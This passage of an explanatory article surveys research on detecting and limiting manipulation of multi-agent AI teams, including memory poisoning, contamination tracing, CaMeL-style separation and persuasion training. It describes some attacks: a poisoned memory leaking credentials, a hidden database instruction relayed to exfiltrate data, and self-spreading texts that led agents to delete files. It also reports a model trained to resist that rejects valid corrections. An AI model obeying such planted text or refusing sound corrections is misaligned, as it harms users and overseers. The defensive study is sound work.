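The table applies the formula to the rates at which Laurmaa's agent broke its rule.

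| Teammates who reversed | Rate without reversals | Rate with reversals | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (earlier version of the experiment) | 33% | 48% | 165 |
| Four | 44% | 74% | 39 |
| Eight | 44% | 98% | 8 |

The formula assumes the measured rates follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are few runs or the rates are near 0% or 100%. An exact calculation for eight reversals gives 12 runs per condition instead of the formula's 8.

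*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) used 250 trials per condition to test whether a short text linking an invented concept to harm would change how agents ranked seven items. By the formula, that is enough to detect a difference of about 13 percentage points even when both rates are near 50%, where variation is greatest. The text affected almost every model when it came before the items but was often less effective after them, so an operator testing a suspect message should keep it where the agent originally read it.

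For a numerical outcome, the formula becomes n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (effect)², where n is the number of runs per condition and σ is the standard deviation between runs. If the supplier team's final estimate has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, detecting the six points that an average handoff adds would take about 98 runs per condition. If one agent is responsible for two handoffs and their effects add up, detecting the combined 12 points would take about 25. A handful of runs would be enough to detect the 60-point change from removing the whole campaign.

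Clean runs work best for detecting gradual manipulation when the operator removes all the suspect material at once. Testing one handoff at a time makes the manipulation hard to detect, because each step is small compared with ordinary variation.

### Predicting the result of a clean run

Repeating a task for every suspect item is too slow while an agent is working. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does the repeated runs in advance and trains a model to predict their results. It checks the stored memories that a single agent retrieves before acting.

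In one example, an agent that books flights has one memory that looks suspicious but is harmless and another that looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the routine-looking memory stops the agent from leaking the user's credentials.

DriftGuard builds its training data as follows:

1. It restores the agent's recorded state just before an action, including its tools and environment.
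2. The agent completes the task with its original memories.
3. A language model rewrites one memory, removing suspected harmful instructions or associations and keeping the useful facts. The agent then completes the task again from the same state.
4. DriftGuard checks four events: whether the agent's next action changed, a successful attack disappeared, a policy violation disappeared, or a failed task succeeded.
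5. It runs the comparison three times and takes the majority result for each event.

Pan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict the four events using only information available before the action. For each memory, the trained model estimates the probability of each event, and the highest of the four becomes the memory's risk score. If the score reaches a threshold, another model rewrites the memory before the agent reads it.

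#### What the tests found

The table shows results for agents running GPT-5.6 Luna. The best alternative was Claude Opus 5, which ranked the memories after reading some examples. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Benchmark | Share of memories that caused one of the four events | AUROC, DriftGuard | AUROC, best alternative | Detected at a 10% false-alarm rate | Genuine alarms at that rate |
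|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 0.94 | 0.80 | 67% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 0.94 | 0.85 | 73% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 0.83 | 0.73 | 55% | 19% |

DriftGuard did worst on MPBench, which covers six classes of attack on several kinds of agent. It missed almost half of the harmful memories there, and about four in five of its alarms would be false.

A false alarm does less harm here than in a system that shuts agents down, because DriftGuard only rewrites the memory. In a separate test with memories that stay dormant until a sensitive topic comes up, DriftGuard reduced attack success from 77.4% to 3.3%, and the agent's success at its real task rose from 11.5% to 56.1%. When a model inspected the memories directly and used the same rewriting method, attack success was 13.9%, so the predictions seem to have helped beyond the rewriting itself.

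DriftGuard added about 1.5 seconds per task. Replaying the task for each memory took roughly 20 times as long.

#### Where it would struggle

The training runs change one memory at a time, so they miss interactions between memories, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. If two notes each describe the supplier's inspection findings as minor, neutralising either one may change nothing because the other remains. DriftGuard would then learn to treat both notes as harmless.

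They also don't guarantee that the rewriting will work against new kinds of attack. Before training, they discarded pairs in which the rewriting had failed to remove the suspected cause or had damaged the useful content, so the training data may underrepresent difficult cases.

The four events also fit the supplier case poorly, because a summary that raises an estimate from 36% to 43% might not change any tool call, break any policy or make the task fail. Pan and colleagues could instead train a model to predict changes in the estimate, but three repetitions would be far too few to measure a seven-point shift.

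### Comparing how two runs unfold

Two runs can be compared on the steps they took as well as on their final answers. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) compared both, using 614 pairs of clean and altered runs on 32 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, all with attached files. A coordinator chose which specialised agent should act next.

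In the altered runs, the researchers damaged the information taken from the files, for example by swapping table columns, blurring images or adding errors to scanned text. These changes imitate accidents rather than deliberate persuasion.

They reduced each run to a sequence of events, such as which agent the coordinator chose and whether a tool worked, and ignored the wording. Their measure of divergence is:

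d = number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other / length of the longer sequence

If the clean run has the events A, B, C and the altered run has A, B, D, B, C, two insertions turn the first into the second. The divergence is 2/5, or 0.4. It ranges from 0 for identical sequences to 1 for completely different ones.

| Sequence of events | Final outcome | Share of altered runs |
|---|---|---|
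| Nearly the same | Changed | 15.3% |
| Different | Same as in the clean run | 40.3% |
| Different | Changed | 39.9% |
| Nearly the same | Same as in the clean run | 4.5% |

An alarm that went off whenever the sequence differed would catch 72% of the runs whose outcome changed. It would also go off in 90% of the altered runs whose outcome did not change, so a different sequence alone is a poor sign of harm.

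In one image task, a watermark caused the team to leave fractions out of its answer, although the agents and tools ran in exactly the same order as in the clean run. In a spreadsheet task, stray symbols in the number cells increased the work from three steps to nine, but the team reached the same answer. Runs with such detours processed a median of 1.5 times as much text as the clean run, while silent failures like the first processed about the normal amount.

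Runs sometimes diverge even when nothing has been altered. Mazhar and colleagues repeated clean runs five times on 20 tasks, with the models set to minimise randomness. The median divergence was 0 but the mean was 0.05, so an operator would have to measure this background divergence before treating a small difference as suspicious.

In the supplier team, the file passes through the same five agents in the same order whether or not anyone is manipulating them, so the divergence could be zero even if one run ended at 20% and the other at 80%. A useful comparison would have to include the estimates and each summary's account of the inspection.

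The first difference between two sequences shows where an influence became visible, which may be well after it entered. A wrong number can pass through several steps before an agent uses it in a calculation. Mazhar and colleagues therefore suggest, but did not test, tracing the records back from that point to possible sources, then replaying the task with each source changed.

### Finding the origin after an alarm

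*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records what each agent read, remembered, received from tools and wrote in each round, with links showing how the information travelled. It then searches backwards from suspicious agents and reruns part of the discussion.

A small neural network scores the agents' responses, and the three highest-scoring responses become starting points. A language model trained for the search then explores the links around each one, choosing which agent and round to examine next and when to stop.

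Another model, GPT-4o-mini, checks whether each part of the resulting trail is harmful and whether the problem came from a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself. PropGuard treats the harmful parts with no harmful predecessor as the origin. It repairs these parts, for example by cleaning a memory or having the agent answer again, and reruns every later step that depended on them.

The table shows results for misleading prompts on common-sense questions. An agent counts as compromised if the attack succeeded on it, and a task counts as protected if the team as a whole withstood the attack.

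| Topology | Agents compromised, no defence | Agents compromised, G-Safeguard | Agents compromised, PropGuard | Tasks protected, no defence | Tasks protected, PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 52.0% | 26.7% | 16.0% | 46.7% | 75.0% |
| Tree | 50.0% | 27.3% | 18.0% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Star | 56.3% | 24.7% | 21.0% | 43.3% | 80.0% |
| Random links | 44.7% | 27.3% | 18.3% | 55.0% | 83.3% |

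The search model was trained only on randomly linked teams, but it transferred reasonably well to the other topologies. With random links, cutting off suspicious parts instead of repairing them reduced the share of protected tasks from 83.3% to 76.7%. The percentages are consistent with about 60 tasks per setting, which would make the difference only four tasks.

PropGuard's search can find attackers even when it starts from other agents. In one memory attack, all three starting points were honest agents that the attackers had influenced. PropGuard followed the links back to every attacker, but it also marked one harmless agent as an origin. That agent had to answer again, and the team still reached the correct answer.

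The supplier case would be harder because the first softened summary, "an inspection with findings", is true. PropGuard might classify it as harmless and identify the later change to "minor findings" as the origin. It would then rerun the discussion from an already slanted summary, and the new estimate could still be too high.

#### Choosing what to inspect

An operator can also save effort by inspecting only selected steps. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses simple rules to choose which actions a language model should examine. A rule can flag a single action, such as a file edit, or a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and later sending something outside.

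The auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reads the agent's task and recent history before the action takes effect. One verdict of "malicious" or three of "suspicious" raises the alarm. The researchers used the same model to improve the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, rewarding detection and penalising false alarms and cost.

They tested the method on 149 recorded runs of agents doing office work, of which 81 were unsafe.

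| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Improved rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The improved version cut the number of audits by 71% and lowered the detection rate by about nine percentage points. But on a separate set of 74 runs, its false-alarm rate was 24.2%, so the 5.9% rate may not hold elsewhere. The researchers also counted an alarm whenever the model provider's safeguards refused an audit request, so some detections may reflect refusals rather than the auditor's judgement.

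Auditing every action caught ten unsafe runs that the improved version missed. In five of them, the rules skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were browser clicks, which the log recorded only as element numbers, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the auditor examined the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

This auditor reads the record and doesn't rerun anything, but the operator could use similar rules to choose which material to test with clean runs. In the supplier team, a rule might flag messages that change the description of the inspection without citing a new document. The operator could then remove them all together.

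### What can go wrong

Testing many sources creates false leads. If an operator tests 20 harmless sources separately at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have an effect. A stricter level reduces this risk but requires more runs.

A large effect doesn't prove manipulation, because removing good evidence also changes the conclusion. The operator has to compare the measured effect with the change the evidence justifies.

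The suspect material may also contain evidence that the team needs. A supplier's letter might give accurate test dates alongside a misleading account of the failed inspection. If the operator removed the whole letter and the estimate changed, they couldn't tell whether the dates or the account had influenced it. Rewriting only the misleading part, as DriftGuard tries to do, requires a person or model to recognise it. If the suspect material is a summary that softens the inspection report, the operator could instead replace it with the report's own words.

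The second run may still contain some of the suspect material. If the operator removes a message about "minor findings" but leaves the same claim in an agent's memory, both runs may end at 80%, and the message would seem to have no effect. Removing items together can reveal such overlaps, but ten suspect items can be removed in 1,023 combinations.

Some tasks can't be repeated under the same conditions. For example, a supplier may have changed its website since the first run, or the team may already have sent the supplier an email. An operator can replay recorded tool responses, but without the suspect material, an agent might make a tool call that no agent made in the first run, so there would be no recorded response to replay.

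If the operator doesn't know what to remove, a fresh team could start from the original documents without the earlier messages, summaries or memories. In the supplier case, that team would probably estimate about 20%, and the gap from 80% would justify an investigation. Smaller gaps would be harder to interpret, because ordinary variation between runs or careless summarising could also cause them. A fresh team would miss the manipulation if the documents themselves were slanted.

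## What limits the harm when detection fails?

Limits on what agents can do are the most dependable safeguard when detection fails, because they work no matter what an agent has come to believe. Other measures make it harder to reach or persuade the agents, but each hinders only some manipulators.

| Measure | Manipulator it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions enforced outside the model | One in any position | Wrong conclusions, and harmful actions that the rules allow |
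| Separating agents that read untrusted material from agents that act | One who writes outside material | Misleading facts that contain no instruction |
| Signed messages with a recorded origin | One who controls the channel | Slanted sources, and a compromised agent that signs its own messages |
| Training to resist persuasion | One who has to persuade honest agents | Slanted documents, and good arguments that agents now reject |
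| Warning prompts | One whose text has a recognisable form | Text that looks like ordinary work |

### Permissions enforced outside the model

An agent's instructions may forbid it to sign contracts, but a manipulator can persuade it to ignore them. Ordinary software can enforce the rule whatever the agent decides. In the brake-parts case, the purchasing system could accept small trial orders from the team and require a person's approval for anything larger. The manipulated team would still report 80%, but the manufacturer would have paid for only one box of parts, which it could test before signing a contract.

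Human approval adds little protection if the approver reads only the team's final summary, which describes the findings as minor. The approver also needs to read the inspection report.

Permissions also limit a compromised agent to the tools its role includes, but they can't stop it from misusing those tools. The drafting agent, for example, has to be able to write recommendations, so it could still write a misleading one.

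### Separating reading from acting

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates reading from acting inside a single agent. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and returns values for the program to use. A web page can influence those values, but it can't add a step to the program.

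In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed that this protection can fail when several such agents work together. They asked a team of three to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and hid in the applicant database an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the coordinator both followed their programs. But the coordinator copied the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent trusted the whole request and added the outside email to its own program.

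One remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a trusted instruction and a set of untrusted values. The model that writes the receiving agent's program gets only the instruction, and the software blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, but the researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed against it.

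The protection makes agents less useful. On 112 tasks from a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because agents had to commit to a program before seeing the data. In the supplier team, an agent that found a mention of a second inspection couldn't request the report unless its program already allowed for that.

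Untrusted values can also decide which branch of a program runs, so gradual manipulation can still affect the outcome. If the program recommends the supplier when the estimate exceeds 70%, softened summaries that raise the estimate to 80% would trigger the recommendation without breaking any rule. Because the software tracks where each value came from, an operator could add a policy that blocks purchases based on the supplier's unverified claims, but Peters-Gill and colleagues didn't test such policies. They also leave shared memory and direct exchanges between peer agents for future work, so their protocol doesn't yet fit a team that passes a file round in a circle.

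Simplified versions of these controls may not work. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of instructions hidden in outside material, tested a CaMeL-style check on agents' commands and found no measurable security gain. Training the model to resist such instructions reduced attack success by 55% for a smaller model and 74% for a larger one. The paper limits its negative result to its own adaptations, so the result doesn't contradict those for the full CaMeL system.

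### Signed messages and recorded origin

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) has agents sign every message and attach a record of the task that produced it and the agents that contributed to it. Receiving agents quarantine unsigned messages, so someone who controls the channel can't forge or alter a message unnoticed. Signatures alone don't reveal a missing message, so the agents would also need to number their messages.

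Other defences can use a record of a message's origin, though the record doesn't show whether the message is misleading. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) tested this with trust labels on material that browser agents read. The labels alone couldn't detect misleading text. Of 80 attacks through the descriptions of web tools, 25 succeeded when a rule stripped down the descriptions without judging their content, and none succeeded when several agents judged the content.

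Under a similar rule, the supplier team could accept dates and document numbers from the supplier's letters but discard their descriptions of the inspection. The team would not have to judge which descriptions were slanted, but it would also lose any honest explanations in the letters.

### A test of four measures together

Paul and Nandy combined signing and restricted permissions with two filters. A sanitiser checks each message's format and length, and uses a classifier to find instructions hidden in data. An anomaly detector looks for unexpected recipients, unusual volumes and odd sequences of messages.

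The measures were tested on a team of six agents that analyses company filings, using 50 attack texts for each of 14 kinds of attack. The table shows how often an attack made an agent act outside its role.

| Defence | Through user input | Through tool output | Through messages between agents | Through the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing added | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
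| Sanitiser added | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Restricted permissions added | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detector added | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four added | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four measures together reduced overall success from 31.2% to 4.2%. However, the last row of their table averages 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks in each category. Some of the results for individual measures are also puzzling. The sanitiser checks messages between agents, yet it made no difference to attacks sent through those messages. Signing stopped almost all of those attacks, although a misled agent would sign an injected instruction like any other message.

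The test also covered only one team and three models from 2024. For each attack, the two researchers reported the highest success rate among the models. They did not adapt the attack texts to the four defences.

This reduction probably wouldn't carry over to gradual influence. "An inspection with findings" contains no instruction for the sanitiser to find, and it reaches the usual recipient in an ordinary message with a valid signature. Summarising can also hide the warning signs that a filter relies on. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes hostile material that standard detectors no longer flagged as toxic once an agent had summarised it in memory. The material still influenced what the agent wrote later.

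Restricted permissions would still work, but in this test they did nothing to stop attacks through messages between agents. Paul and Nandy's measure of success would also miss the manipulation of the supplier team, because an agent that raises its estimate from 36% to 43% is still acting within its role.

### Training agents to resist persuasion

Permissions don't protect the team's conclusion, so another approach is to make the agents harder to mislead. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*. After a model answered a multiple-choice question, they spent three turns arguing for a wrong answer if the model had been right, or for the right answer if it had been wrong.

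They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of responses, rewarding the better one in each pair. One version learned only to resist misleading arguments, while a balanced version also learned to accept valid corrections. They also tried prompting the original model to be cautious. Accuracy in the table is measured after three turns of misleading persuasion.

| Version | Accuracy, safety questions | Corrections accepted, safety questions | Accuracy, knowledge questions | Corrections accepted, knowledge questions |
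|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.21% | 71.65% | 1.25% | 98.74% |
| Cautious prompt | 13.65% | 87.34% | 1.96% | 98.60% |
| Trained only to resist | 89.44% | 1.22% | 34.07% | 14.35% |
| Balanced training | 76.54% | 70.33% | 9.93% | 89.44% |

On safety questions, balanced training raised accuracy from 4.21% to 76.54%, and the model still accepted 70.33% of valid corrections, almost as many as before. Both figures matter because a model can resist every misleading argument by never changing its answer. The version trained only to resist had the highest accuracy but accepted almost no corrections. In the supplier team, an agent trained that way might keep its estimate at 20% even after the supplier passed a stricter inspection.

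Balanced training helped much less on knowledge questions, where accuracy reached only 9.93%. A*STAR's *AI’s peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026) reports the rise to 76.54% without mentioning that it applies only to safety questions. Assessing a supplier is probably closer to a knowledge question than to a safety question.

True and false arguments took the same form in this experiment, so the model had to rely on what it already knew to tell them apart. An agent with the inspection report would have more evidence, but Tan and colleagues didn't test models that could consult documents. The arguments also came from a user and stated the desired answer openly, so the results don't show whether training would help against small changes in a teammate's summary.

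### Warning agents about text that spreads itself

Adding a warning to an agent's instructions takes far fewer resources than training. In *Mind Viruses*, an August 2026 preprint, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues tested such a warning against texts that persuade agents to copy them and pass them on. The agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history afterwards, so a text could persist only in their files. To find effective texts, the researchers had a language model repeatedly rewrite them and kept the versions that spread best. Some of these texts persuaded agents to delete a user's files or run an unknown installation script.

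A one-paragraph warning about ideas that promote their own spread stopped the texts in the main test. The warning also worked against new texts developed specifically to get past it, and some warned agents persuaded the agents carrying a text to remove it. Testing against adapted texts gives stronger evidence than testing against fixed ones, although a different search method might find a text that gets past the warning.

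These texts were easy to recognise because they contained explicit requests for agents to copy them. A softened summary can spread without such a request because the next agent will repeat it as part of its normal work. Tan and colleagues' more general prompt to be cautious had almost no effect on knowledge questions. A warning could also make influence harder to detect, as the prompt to disregard passing remarks did in Duzan and Cooper Stickland's experiment.

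The experiment also suggests a safeguard that doesn't depend on agents detecting manipulation. Each agent could edit a file that the software added to its instructions at the start of every session. Agents that stored the text in this file passed it on in 55% of later attempts, compared with 17% for agents that stored it elsewhere. An operator could therefore make the file read-only, although the agents could then no longer use it to record useful lessons.

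### What TAMAS measures

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, built a benchmark for attacks on teams of agents. It contains 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks in education, law, finance, healthcare and news, and each team has four agents. They tested ten models with six types of attack:

- Direct injection adds a harmful instruction to the user's request.
- Impersonation claims that the request comes from someone in authority.
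- Indirect injection hides an instruction in material that the agents read.
- A Byzantine agent gives false or nonsensical answers.
- Colluding agents work together towards a harmful goal.
- Contradicting agents disrupt the task with conflicting information.

The benchmark's Effective Robustness Score (ERS) combines safety under attack, S, with the success rate on harmless tasks, P. The published scores match this formula:

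ERS = 2SP / (S + P)

For GPT-4o in one team with a central coordinator, S was 36.5 and P was 79. The ERS was 50, below the simple average of 58, because the formula gives more weight to the lower number. This prevents a team from earning a high score by refusing every task.

The benchmark's six attacks don't include slow influence. Kavathekar and colleagues state that their Byzantine agent doesn't rely on persuasion or subtlety. The colluding agents are closer to slow influence, but the benchmark measures whether they complete a harmful task, not how far they shift their honest teammates' views. The harmless tasks are ordinary assignments, such as writing and posting an article, so the ERS wouldn't directly show that a defence had made agents reject valid corrections.

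### What the team gives up

Automated checks don't have to slow a team down much. Paul and Nandy's four measures added 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds. Human approval can take hours or days, so the manufacturer might reserve it for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as signing a long contract.

Blocking honest messages can do more harm. Paul and Nandy report a false-alarm rate of 2.3% for the sanitiser's classifier. If that rate applied independently to each of the supplier team's ten handoffs, the classifier would flag at least one message in about a fifth of honest assessments. Blocking that message could stop an agent from reminding the others that the supplier failed its inspection. Removing links between agents, or leaving the reasons out of their handoffs, can also suppress corrections.

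A trial order delays the full contract, but it limits the manufacturer's loss without restricting what the agents can tell one another.
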